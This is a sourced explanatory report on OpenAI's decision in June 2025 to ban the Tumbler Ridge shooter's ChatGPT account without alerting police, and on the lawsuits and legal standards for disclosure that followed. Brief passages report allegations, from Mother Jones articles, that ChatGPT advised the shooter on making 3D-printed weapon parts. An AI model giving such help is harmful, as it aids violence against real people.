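# OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Account: The Decision Not to Alert Police and What Followed

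## The shooting and how OpenAI's earlier knowledge came out

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in northeastern British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had closed an account on which she described gun violence. Some of its staff had wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company decided not to. That decision became public ten days after the attack. In response, Canadian ministers have made demands of OpenAI, and people and public bodies have filed 41 lawsuits claiming that it should have warned the police.

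### The attack

Van Rootselaar first shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at the family home. She then drove to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, which had 191 students in grades 7 to 12. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force that polices the town, received a report of a shooter there at about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time. According to B.C. RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), a news release from the following day, local officers arrived within two minutes and came under fire as they approached. In the school they found six people dead: a 39-year-old educator, three girls aged 12 and two boys aged 12 and 13. They also found the shooter dead, with what appeared to be a self-inflicted injury.

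Two people survived gunshot wounds, though news reports often give the number of injured as 27. That figure appears to combine two seriously wounded people, aged 12 and 19, who were airlifted to hospital, with about 25 others who went to the local clinic for assessment. The RCMP said the assessments at the clinic had found "no discernible physical injuries".

Reports also differ on the number of dead, mainly because "nine" can refer to two different counts. On the evening of the attack, police counted six victims at the school, two at the home and one who had died on the way to hospital, according to B.C. RCMP's *Police Emergency Alert incident in Tumbler Ridge cancelled* (2026). That made nine victims, or ten dead with the shooter. But the person thought to have died on the way to hospital was alive, and the next day the RCMP corrected the total to nine dead "including the shooter". A first-day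 report of nine killed therefore repeats the police error, while a later report of nine dead usually counts Van Rootselaar and her eight victims. CTV News' *RCMP provide an update on Tumbler Ridge, B.C. mass shooting* (2026) gives the later total in its headline. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge B.C. school shooting* was corrected from nine killed to eight, and Joannou, Shen and Depner's report for The Canadian Press (2026) carries a correction from ten killed to eight.

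### How the June 2025 ban became public

ChatGPT is a computer program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language, and people use it for anything from homework to intimate personal troubles. OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs of misuse and flags some for trained staff, who can read them and decide what to do.

In June 2025 the software flagged Van Rootselaar's account. Staff reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it without making a referral, a report that a company makes to police on its own initiative.

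OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting, but neither side has given the exact day. It was probably February 11 or later, since the police first named Van Rootselaar that day and OpenAI says it gave them information about her and her use of ChatGPT. It was no later than February 20, when the American news agency AP published a statement from OpenAI that it had already contacted the police. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reports that Staff Sergeant Kris Clark of the RCMP confirmed the contact on February 21. The police had not mentioned it in their early releases. B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), dated February 13, says only that a specialized team was examining the suspect's "online activity and digital footprint".

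The public learned of the ban from The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which appeared on Friday, February 20. Two other reports support that date. AP credited the Journal with the first report and dated OpenAI's statement to that Friday. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) is time-stamped 12:30 a.m. UTC on February 21, which was 7:30 p.m. on February 20 in New York.

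Unnamed people "familiar with the matter" told the Journal that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. They said some employees had read these as a sign of possible real violence and had urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. By the Journal's count, about a dozen staff took part in the debate. An OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed the ban and said the company had not made a referral because the activity did not meet its test of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The Journal quoted none of Van Rootselaar's messages, so readers could not judge which employees were right.

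### Chronology

- June 2025: OpenAI flags, reviews and bans Van Rootselaar's account. It does not tell the police.
- February 10, 2026: Van Rootselaar kills eight people and herself.
- February 11: The RCMP names her and corrects the number of victims to eight.
- By February 20, exact day not public: OpenAI contacts the RCMP.
- February 20: The Wall Street Journal reveals the ban and the staff debate, and OpenAI confirms that it considered a referral.
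- February 23: Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, summons OpenAI's safety team, as Osman (2026) reports in *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.
- February 24: The team meets Solomon and other ministers. He tells reporters the next morning that "of course a failure" occurred, according to Taylor (2026), in *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*.
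- February 26: OpenAI writes to Solomon with its account of the ban and of a second account that Van Rootselaar had used.
- March 5: Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Solomon has asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to have a year of flagged messages checked again.
- By March 10: The mother of a girl wounded at the school sues OpenAI.
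- Late April: A local newspaper prints a letter in which Altman apologizes to the town, as Fortune (2026) reports.
- April 29: Victims' families sue in federal court in California.
- July 7: British Columbia announces that it may sue, the subject of The Canadian Press' *B.C. may 'use the courts' to sue OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In B.C. RCMP's *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation* (2026), the police add that their own investigation is still open and that a coroner's inquest is to come.
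- September 2: Lawyers file thirty more lawsuits. Premier David Eby blames OpenAI for leaving mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province files its own suit later in the month.
- By September 24: The American magazine Mother Jones publishes a first article on the chat logs, the stored record of what Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT wrote to each other.
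- October 6: US prosecutors announce the arrest of James Bryant of Bellingham, Washington, on a charge of conspiring in the attack.
- October 14: A grand jury indicts Bryant, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026) reports.
- October 30: British Columbia's privacy commissioner discloses that OpenAI is fighting an order to produce documents, the subject of The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).
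- November 18: OpenAI and Altman ask a judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*.
- Late November: Mother Jones publishes a second article, which Joveski (2026) summarizes in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*.
- December 3: Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley orders the release of most of the chat logs on December 8, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports.

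### How far to trust the evidence

As of early December 2026, the chat logs are still not public, so almost everything known about them comes from people with a reason to be selective about what they disclose. Some of these sources can support much stronger claims than others.

The RCMP is the best source for the physical facts of the attack, but it revised some of its first statements, and where it did, the later release is safer to rely on. It changed the number of victims and its description of a weapon from the school, which it called a "modified handgun" on February 11 and a modified rifle by February 13. Deputy Commissioner Dwayne McDonald also said on February 11 that he believed the suspect had acted alone. No one has alleged a second shooter, but the charge against Bryant means that US prosecutors now believe someone else helped.

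The central claim in the Journal's article no longer depends on unnamed people, because OpenAI confirmed on the day of publication that it had banned the account and had considered telling the police. The size of the debate and the pleas to company leaders are less certain because those details still depend on unnamed people. The Journal's reporters presumably know who their sources are and how close they were to the decision, but readers do not, and an employee who had argued for a referral would have an obvious reason to want that known after the killings. Repetition by other outlets adds little support. When Fortune wrote in April that a dozen staffers "reportedly" debated the matter, it was repeating the Journal's reporting.

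OpenAI's own statements are most credible where they hurt the company. The fullest is the February 26 letter to Solomon from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy. She conceded that the company's system for catching banned users who return had missed Van Rootselaar's second account, and that under its current rules OpenAI would refer the first account to police. A company facing lawsuits has little reason to invent either point. Her statement that staff saw no "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025 is harder to rely on, because outsiders could not read the messages and OpenAI now has to defend that judgement in court. O'Leary also does not say who decided not to alert police or whether anyone objected.

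The plaintiffs still have to prove the allegations in their lawsuits. A US federal judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes that the alleged facts are true, so a ruling that lets the cases continue would not establish them. The plaintiffs allege that two of the OpenAI reviewers who read the account's messages judged the danger of serious physical harm to be credible and advised the company to alert the authorities in Canada. McIntyre reports this alongside OpenAI's position that the threat did not meet its threshold. The two accounts can both be true, since reviewers may recommend one thing and their superiors decide another, and the Journal described such a disagreement. The plaintiffs' version is more specific than the Journal's "some employees", but it remains an allegation until testimony or a document supports it.

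Press accounts of the chat logs come mainly from one journalist, Mark Follman of Mother Jones. The British Columbia news site The Tyee also carried his work, as Follman (2026), *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) noted that his September article did not disclose its sources. His November article relied on several people he did not name. Follman was still seeking answers from OpenAI after the September article appeared, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*.

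Corley's ruling gives these accounts some support. She rejected OpenAI's request to seal the logs as a whole partly because media coverage had already made many of the conversations public, which suggests that the published versions resemble the record. However, she did not certify any particular quotation, and a magazine article can hold only a few of the thousands of messages that Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT exchanged. The release on December 8 should let readers check quotations and read them in context. It will not include the conversations about weapons and explosives, which Corley held back while the parties work out a narrower sealing proposal. Those conversations may include the ones behind some of the most serious claims in the November article, which concern 3D-printed weapon parts.

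Sworn filings carry more weight than ordinary pleadings, because knowingly lying in one is a crime. The main example is the criminal complaint against Bryant. According to The Canadian Press' *FBI reveals what was in the killer's mind in Tumbler Ridge* (2026), FBI special agent Joseph Rico swore to an account of Bryant's contact with Van Rootselaar on the messaging platform Discord. (A complaint in a civil lawsuit, such as those against OpenAI, is signed by lawyers and usually contains no sworn testimony.) Even so, Rico was setting out the prosecution's case. The grand jury that indicted Bryant had to find only probable cause, a much lower bar than proof at trial, and no trial has tested the evidence. Rico swore that the two spoke daily in the six months before the killings, which means from about August 2025. His account is therefore good evidence of how the attack took shape, but much weaker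 evidence of what OpenAI's reviewers could have seen in June.

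## How the account was flagged, debated and banned in June 2025

The system OpenAI had built to catch dangerous users determined what its reviewers could see and do in June 2025. The best description of it from that year is OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a blog post dated August 26. The post appeared two months after the ban, so it does not prove what the rules were in June. But OpenAI wrote it more than five months before the shooting, when it had no reason to defend the decision, and in that respect it is better evidence than the company's later statements.

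### OpenAI's review process in mid-2025

Most of the August post concerns people in emotional distress. OpenAI published it after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, and gave violence against others one short paragraph. The process in that paragraph has four steps:

1. OpenAI's systems detect a user who appears to be planning to harm others.
2. They route the user's conversations into "specialized pipelines" for review.
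3. A small team reads the conversations. Its members have training in OpenAI's usage policies and the authority to act, which includes banning the account.
4. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement".

The word "may" left OpenAI free not to report even a case that met the test. OpenAI also had few options between banning a user and calling the police. Reviewers might have been able to send a warning, though OpenAI did not fully list their powers, but it would have reached only the user. OpenAI introduced parental controls only in autumn 2025. These can alert the parents of a distressed teenager, but only if parent and child have linked their accounts.

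OpenAI also wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy. That rule treats self-harm separately from violence against others, though the two dangers often occur in the same person. An April 2026 Mother Jones article, which drew on interviews with five leaders in threat assessment, described suicidality as a core factor in many mass shootings. (Threat assessment means gathering information on a worrying person from several sources, judging the danger and choosing an intervention.) A sensible reviewer who found both suicidal and violent messages on one account would presumably weigh them together, but the August post did not require it.

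The reviewers' training matters too. Someone who knows OpenAI's usage policies well can tell whether a user has broken the company's rules, but judging whether that user is likely to shoot anyone takes a different skill. In her February 2026 letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts "now help us assess difficult cases", which suggests that they had a smaller role or none in June 2025. The families' lawyers, however, describe the OpenAI staff who reviewed the account as trained threat-assessment professionals. Both descriptions could be accurate if specialists from another part of the company joined the review, but the August post mentions only the small team.

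OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on April 28, 2026, describes the process more fully. By then the company was facing a lawsuit over the shooting and had changed its rules, so the details may not apply to 2025. OpenAI lists detection tools including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), blocklists, and software that matches files against known prohibited material. Trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. OpenAI reserves that stage for a limited number of cases.

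The August 2025 post does not mention a deeper investigation, but OpenAI probably had some form of one. It already had an investigations team in 2024, and it told AFP (2026) that it found Van Rootselaar's account through an investigative process that looks for use related to violent activity.

Staff who wanted to call the RCMP in June 2025 were asking for something OpenAI rarely did. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of a later Wall Street Journal report, the company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to police. By spring 2026, its service had more than 800 million users and handled over 2.5 billion queries a day. OpenAI has since become much more willing to report cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) gives the company's figure of more than 200 referrals in the third quarter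 of 2026.

### From the flag to the ban

The Wall Street Journal reported that Van Rootselaar described gun violence over several days and that an automated review system flagged the descriptions. OpenAI has confirmed the detection, citing systems that scan for misuse in its statement to Bloomberg and an investigative process in its statement to AFP. Software may have raised the flag and investigators then followed up, which would fit both statements and the Journal's report.

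It is unclear whether the flag came on the first or last of those days. The timing matters because a single violent scene could easily be part of a story or a game. A user who returns to the subject day after day gives a reviewer more reason for concern, even if each message alone could still be fiction.

In one of the April lawsuits, lawyers for the wounded girl Maya Gebala allege that OpenAI's systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR. If the quotation is accurate, the word "planning" looks bad for OpenAI, whose position is that staff saw no credible and imminent planning. However, the phrase reads like the name of a category into which software sorts messages. Such a category would not show which of the two the software had detected,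 activity or planning, or what the people who then read the messages concluded.

When British Columbia announced its own lawsuit in September, Attorney General Niki Sharma told reporters that the conversation was "so alarming that it triggered an internal review by OpenAI employees" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The review itself is weak evidence of alarm, because under the process OpenAI described, human review follows whenever its systems detect a user who seems to be planning violence. The number of employees involved, about a dozen, is stronger evidence, because a discussion that large was probably not routine if a small team handles these cases. Some of them urged the company's leaders to contact Canadian police.

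Later reports described the debate less precisely. Fox News wrote that around a dozen employees "were aware of" the messages, a weaker claim than the Journal's that they debated what to do. Fortune wrote that a dozen staffers debated whether to alert the authorities "but ultimately decided not to", which implies that the staffers made the decision, whereas the Journal had attributed it to OpenAI's leaders. The Journal also said only that "some" employees saw a sign of real violence, and how the group divided is not public, so its report does not support the claim that a dozen people asked for the police to be called and were refused.

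In late April 2025, weeks before the Tumbler Ridge account was flagged, OpenAI learned of the shooting at Florida State University, found an account it believed belonged to the suspect, and gave the information to law enforcement without being asked. That shooting had already happened, so staff did not have to predict whether the user would become violent.

OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account that same month. According to Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*, the company said it did so because she misused the chatbot "in furtherance of violent activities". If OpenAI thought she was using its product to further violence, its decision not to call the police seems hard to explain.

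OpenAI banned the account without alerting police because it applied a different test to each decision. To ban her, reviewers had to find that she had broken the usage policies, which violent content can do even if the user doesn't intend to act on it. A police referral required a credible and imminent danger. A wrongful ban also does much less harm than a wrongful referral, since OpenAI can restore an account but cannot undo an armed police visit. A company can reasonably set a lower bar for bans, but the gap meant that OpenAI could judge someone too dangerous to keep as a customer without warning anyone around her.

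### Who decided against calling the police

OpenAI and those suing it agree that the company considered referring the account to police and did not, but they disagree about who made that decision. Global News covered the version in the families' April lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), citing a Guardian report, describes the allegation about Altman in the province's September 21 lawsuit.

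| Whose account | Advice from staff | Who decided against a referral | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal | Some employees urged leaders to alert Canadian police | OpenAI leaders, not named | Reported; OpenAI confirms only that it considered a referral |
| OpenAI's spokeswoman, February | No comment on it | "The company", because the case fell short of its threshold | The ban and the lack of a referral are confirmed; the judgement is OpenAI's own |
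| Families' April lawsuits, in Global News | Safety team members wanted to act | "Company leaders", who overruled them | Alleged |
| September 2 lawsuits, in Bond | The Intelligence and Investigations team recommended telling the RCMP | Chris Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Alleged; OpenAI denies that Lehane took part |
| British Columbia's lawsuit, in Weichel and Bot Mutiny | The review team recommended a referral to the RCMP | Altman and other leaders, who overruled it | Alleged |

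The best supported claim in these accounts is that someone senior decided against the advice of at least some staff. The Journal reported this before any of the lawsuits were filed, and OpenAI's explanation does not contradict it.

The evidence for Altman's personal involvement is weaker. The Journal's February article referred to "OpenAI leaders" without naming him. British Columbia's lawsuit does name him, but according to Bot Mutiny, the province bases this on OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm what the newspaper's sources said. Altman wrote in a letter to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities, but this does not show whether he made the decision or first heard of it after the shooting.

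The September 2 plaintiffs go furthest, alleging that OpenAI's public relations and public policy department overruled the investigators because it was worried about the company's image. Lehane, a veteran political strategist, runs the department as chief global affairs officer and is not a defendant. Lawyers for Deidre Rushlow, a teacher at the school, state in her complaint "on information and belief" that the decision came from Lehane or someone in his chain of command, and that Altman ratified it. American lawyers use that phrase for things they have reason to think true but do not know at first hand. The wording "Lehane or someone in his chain of command" also suggests that the lawyers did not know who had decided.

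Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators reported to him. Kwon also denied that political or public relations factors played any role. He said the Intelligence and Investigations team and the legal department both report to him, set the standards for referrals and apply them to difficult cases.

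Kwon's denial that Lehane was involved deserves some weight, even though he was not under oath and his employer is the defendant. He is well placed to know who reports to whom, and the plaintiffs could easily expose a false statement once they obtain company records. But his answer was narrower than the families' question. In the remarks Bond quoted, he did not say who made the decision, whether the investigators had recommended a referral, or what Altman knew. If he is right about Lehane, the plaintiffs lose their explanation of why OpenAI stayed silent, though they could still be right that someone overruled the investigators.

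Only internal messages or testimony can show what the employees recommended and who turned them down, so the release of the chat logs will not resolve this.

### The reasons OpenAI gave, and a reply from specialists

OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. In a statement carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the company also said that alerting the authorities more broadly could cause unintended harm.

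These reasons have some merit. As OpenAI pointed out in its April 2026 post, people discuss violence with ChatGPT because they are writing fiction, studying history, following the news or frightened themselves. Police who visit a home because someone wrote a violent short story could terrify the family, and the visit could go badly wrong if the person is in a mental health crisis. Users also mind being watched. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report some of them, Noor Al-Sibai of the technology site Futurism wrote that people were "incensed". That reaction came too late to influence the June decision, but OpenAI could easily have foreseen it.

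According to Inshorts's summary of a later Journal report, staff argued at a meeting for alerting the police more often, while the legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. It is unclear from the summary whether the meeting concerned Van Rootselaar.

Threat assessment specialists have heard such reasons before. A leading specialist who works in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that organisations often worry about a person but have internal hurdles and biases about the police, "and then they talk themselves out of it". They dwell on what will happen if the report is wrong. By then they have also written down their concern, so if the person goes on to kill, there will be a written record that they knew. Mother Jones called the worry about overreporting a chronic pitfall, and noted that after many mass shootings a relative, teacher or colleague turned out to have seen warning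 signs without having the full picture.

A source in Canadian law enforcement told the magazine more bluntly that the ban "looks to me like they were trying to limit their corporate risk". On this view, OpenAI protected itself by cutting ties with a dangerous customer, who could move to another chatbot. Another specialist, with decades of experience, said that people often work around a ban and carry on developing their ideas. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which does not reveal OpenAI's motive but shows that a ban alone could do little more than interrupt her use of ChatGPT for a while. The ban also meant that the company could no longer monitor an account it knew to be worrying.

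These critics have practical experience that OpenAI's reviewers may have lacked, but there are reasons to be cautious about their criticism. They spoke after the killings, when the right decision looked obvious, and the June messages were not public, so they were probably comparing the case with others they knew. Specialists also tend to see the cases that turned out to be serious, and fewer of the users who wrote something alarming but never hurt anyone. Mother Jones disclosed that its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, although the article also cites a person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety work who said its safety leaders take preventing harm very seriously.

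The specialists' argument is strongest as a criticism of how OpenAI framed the choice. A visit by armed officers is the most drastic thing a report can lead to. A threat assessment team might instead start by asking the school or a doctor what they knew, then decide whether anyone should visit. OpenAI's stated worry about distress applies less to such inquiries. However, the company could not be sure that the police would respond so carefully, and its August 2025 post mentions no other outside body to which it could refer a user who threatened others.

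Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run a nonprofit that studies AI risks, raised a different objection. He told NPR that the only people looking at AI companies' safety systems are those who make money from them. His point holds even if everyone involved in June 2025 acted in good faith, because OpenAI wrote the test for alerting police, applied it, and answered to no one outside the company when it decided that a case didn't meet it.

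### What the reviewers could not see

OpenAI's reviewers had to judge the user by what she typed. Even under the fuller process that OpenAI described in 2026, reviewers assess only the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. Mother Jones concluded that such companies probably know nothing about a user beyond what she does on their platform.

Much of the information that would have made Van Rootselaar's messages more worrying was outside her ChatGPT account. Local police had been to her home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns from it, the Journal reported. After the attack, journalists also found that she had made a game simulating a mass shooting on Roblox, a platform where users build and share games, and had posted pictures of herself at a gun range. Not all of these events have public dates, so some may have happened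 after June 2025, but at least one police visit came earlier, in 2023, after she started a fire.

The police could not see the chats. A classmate or stranger can notice a threatening post on social media and report it, but normally only the user and OpenAI can see a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI was therefore the only organisation that could have connected this user's conversations with what the police knew, by telling the police about the chats.

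The reviewers' ignorance of the police visits is an awkward defence for OpenAI. It helps explain why they might have found the danger hard to judge, and outsiders should not blame them for failing to weigh visits they didn't know about. But reviewers who know they are seeing only a small part of someone's life also have less reason to be confident that the person is harmless. O'Leary accepted part of this point in February 2026, when she wrote that a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT.

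Employees who wanted to call the Canadian police must have known, or at least guessed, that Van Rootselaar was in Canada. They may also have had clues to her age and state of mind. Judge Corley's December ruling, as quoted by The Canadian Press, described the user in the chat logs as someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The reviewers could have read this if Van Rootselaar wrote it before the ban, but not if she wrote it only on her second account.

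OpenAI may see even less of some users' conversations. Companies that buy its "enterprise" plans keep control of their own data, and the terms largely prevent OpenAI from seeing their employees' conversations. More than 9 million people at over a million businesses used ChatGPT through such plans by the spring of 2026, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an AI industry source with knowledge of the company's safety operations called the area "a total blind spot". He doubted that OpenAI or its competitors would be motivated to monitor the accounts, because they sell the plans partly on a promise to look only in exceptional circumstances, such as a subpoena.

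That gap played no part in June 2025, when OpenAI's systems found Van Rootselaar's messages and its staff read them. It could matter in other cases. One threat assessment leader described to the magazine half a dozen recent cases in which a potentially violent person had used a chatbot, most involving a risk of violence at a corporate workplace. Investigators found the chatbot use only because they were already looking into those people for other reasons.

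## The "credible and imminent" threshold for telling police

OpenAI defends its June 2025 decision not to alert police by citing its threshold for telling them, which AP reported as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A case has to meet every part of that test, so reviewers who believed a user meant to kill someone, but saw no sign that it would happen soon, would have had no grounds under it to call the police.

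OpenAI has never publicly explained exactly what would meet this threshold. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) read 27 public documents from six American AI companies for *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* and found that none disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral. They noted that "imminent and credible" describes only a degree of risk. Outsiders therefore have to start from the ordinary meaning of the words.

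### What each part requires

"Serious physical harm" is the easiest part to judge, because it depends on the act the user describes. A shooting or a bombing qualifies, but a plan to smash someone's car or ruin their reputation does not.

"To others" excludes users who endanger only themselves, which fits OpenAI's practice at the time of not referring self-harm cases to police. It doesn't require a named victim, so a threat to shoot whoever is in a shopping centre would count. But the people must be real rather than invented characters, so a reviewer often can't decide whether this part is met without also deciding whether the user is serious.

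A credible threat reflects a real intention and comes from a user who has some means of carrying it out. Evidence of intention might include the names of real people or places, a grievance against them, or a return to the subject outside any story. Evidence of means might be a gun in the house or a visit to the target building. "Credible" is presumably a lower standard than "probable", since reviewers can take a threat seriously and still expect that it won't be carried out, but OpenAI's published wording does not indicate how much lower.

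"Imminent" means that the harm is about to happen. A planned date, a goodbye message or travel to the target with a weapon would show this. But "about to" has no fixed length. Most people would call an attack planned for Friday imminent, but not one planned for the next school year. Reviewers could easily disagree about cases in between.

### OpenAI's changing words

The wording published closest in time to the ban, in OpenAI's August 2025 blog post, was "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". It did not include the word "credible", which appears in the statements OpenAI made after the shooting. The addition may have changed little, since reviewers may already have used the word in June and would hardly have called a threat imminent if they didn't believe it. But O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI had worked with outside experts "several months ago" to refine its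 criteria for imminent and credible risk. The February wording may therefore partly describe a later test than the one reviewers applied in June.

OpenAI's account of what its reviewers failed to find also varies. AP reported that the company did not identify "credible or imminent planning", while the phrase in O'Leary's letter is "credible and imminent planning". The first wording means that the planning was neither credible nor imminent, but the second would still be true if the planning was credible but not imminent.

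The wording matters because the September plaintiffs allege, according to Bond, that OpenAI's investigators decided the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people". O'Leary's sentence is compatible with that allegation, while AP's is hard to reconcile with it. But AP was paraphrasing the company, and the reporter may have introduced the "or", so O'Leary's signed letter is the more reliable source for OpenAI's wording.

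Both versions also replace the "risk" in the test with "planning". Someone can be a serious risk without having a plan, or without typing one into ChatGPT. If reviewers looked only for a plan, they applied a stricter test than the one OpenAI described to the press. The letter may have used "planning" as shorthand, and only internal records could show which test reviewers applied.

By April 2026 OpenAI had loosened the wording. It wrote of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", dropping "serious physical", and said "we notify law enforcement" instead of its earlier "may refer". Press summaries have added other variants. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, for example, uses "immediate risk", which sounds more urgent than "imminent".

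The test may also have differed between countries. A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations told Mother Jones that the triggers for a referral can vary with national regulation. Cheon and colleagues found no company document stating that the criteria depend on where a user lives.

### Older rules for breaking a confidence

OpenAI's test resembles rules that lawmakers and judges wrote for people and companies that hold confidential information, and three of those rules are useful comparisons.

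| Rule | Harm | Strength of belief | Timing | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test, as AP reported it | Serious physical harm to others | Credible risk | Imminent | No need to identify one |
| US Stored Communications Act | Death or serious physical injury | Good-faith belief in an emergency | Disclosure cannot wait | Any person |
| US health privacy rule | Serious threat to health or safety | Good-faith belief | Imminent | No need to identify one |
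| Smith v. Jones (Canada) | Serious bodily harm or death | Clear danger | Imminent, but weighed with the other factors | Identifiable person or group |

The Stored Communications Act generally bars email and messaging providers from disclosing what their customers write. Its emergency exception, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), lets a provider give relevant messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that someone could die or be seriously hurt and that the emergency calls for disclosure "without delay", according to the text published by FindLaw.

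The exception does not contain the word "imminent". Its phrase about delay concerns how soon the provider must speak, not how soon the attack will come. If a company learns that someone is preparing a shooting but not when, the missing date is arguably a reason to speak at once. Cheon and colleagues read the phrase more strictly, as a form of imminence requirement. The history of the law favours the looser reading. An earlier version applied only where a provider "reasonably believes" there is "immediate danger". Congress struck out that version in 2002, according to the amendment notes in the official US Code (US Government Publishing Office [GPO], 2010). The replacement text requires good faith and omits "immediate".

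This exception may have done little to help OpenAI tell the RCMP. The Act's next paragraph deals separately with foreign governments and covers only disclosures that they order under an agreement with the United States. In December 2026, Judge Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Neither point explains why OpenAI did not alert police in June 2025, since its February statement and O'Leary's letter attribute that decision to the company's own threshold and mention no legal bar.

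American doctors and health insurers are covered by a separate privacy rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. Its exception for serious threats, 45 C.F.R. 164.512(j), uses the word "imminent". Cheon and colleagues explain that a doctor who believes in good faith that a threat is serious and imminent may tell someone reasonably able to prevent or reduce it, including the intended victim. The rule presumes good faith if the doctor relied on actual knowledge or a "credible representation". "Credible" therefore describes the information the doctor received, whereas in OpenAI's test it describes the risk. The exception also covers patients who may harm themselves.

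The Canadian rule comes from the Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *Smith v. Jones*. A man charged with sexually assaulting a sex worker in Vancouver saw a psychiatrist at his lawyer's request. After the lawyer told him the consultation was privileged, the man described detailed plans to murder other sex workers in the city's Downtown Eastside. The psychiatrist thought the man would probably offend again without treatment, and went to court when he learned that the sentencing judge would not hear this.

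The court held that even lawyer-client privilege gives way to an imminent risk of death or serious bodily harm to an identifiable person or group. Judges must consider the clarity, seriousness and imminence of the danger. In a 2020 ruling excerpted in Alexi's *Can solicitor-client privilege be set aside in the interest of public safety?*, an Ontario judge later framed clarity as the question of whether there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group.

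Smith v. Jones bears directly on the Tumbler Ridge decision in two ways. First, its factors carry different weights in different cases, so a very clear and very serious danger may make up for some doubt about timing. Second, the court seems to have used "imminent" loosely. The published summary gives no date for the planned murders, and the judges took from October 1998 to March 1999 to decide the appeal, while the order allowing disclosure was on hold. They still described the man as an imminent danger, so they can hardly have meant that he would kill someone within days.

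All three rules permit disclosure but do not require it. In Smith v. Jones, the first judge ruled that the psychiatrist must tell the police and prosecutors, but the province's Court of Appeal changed that obligation into permission, and the Supreme Court left the change in place. Whether some other law gave OpenAI a duty to warn is a question for the lawsuits.

The Supreme Court also limited disclosure to the parts of the psychiatrist's evidence that showed the danger. Three dissenting judges would have withheld the man's own words and released only the psychiatrist's opinion. A warning therefore doesn't have to include everything the person said. OpenAI could have protected some of Van Rootselaar's privacy by sending police a short summary of its concern and leaving them to seek the full conversations through a court.

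These rules tell people with a legal duty of confidentiality when they may break it. OpenAI used a similar test to decide when to alert police, although, as Cheon and colleagues point out, AI companies owe no professional duty of confidentiality. The company can fairly reply that people confide in ChatGPT much as they might in a counsellor. But its test was at least as strict as the one for breaking lawyer-client privilege, which is among the most protected confidences in Canadian law. It was arguably stricter, because OpenAI's wording makes imminence a separate condition, while the Canadian court weighs it with the other factors.

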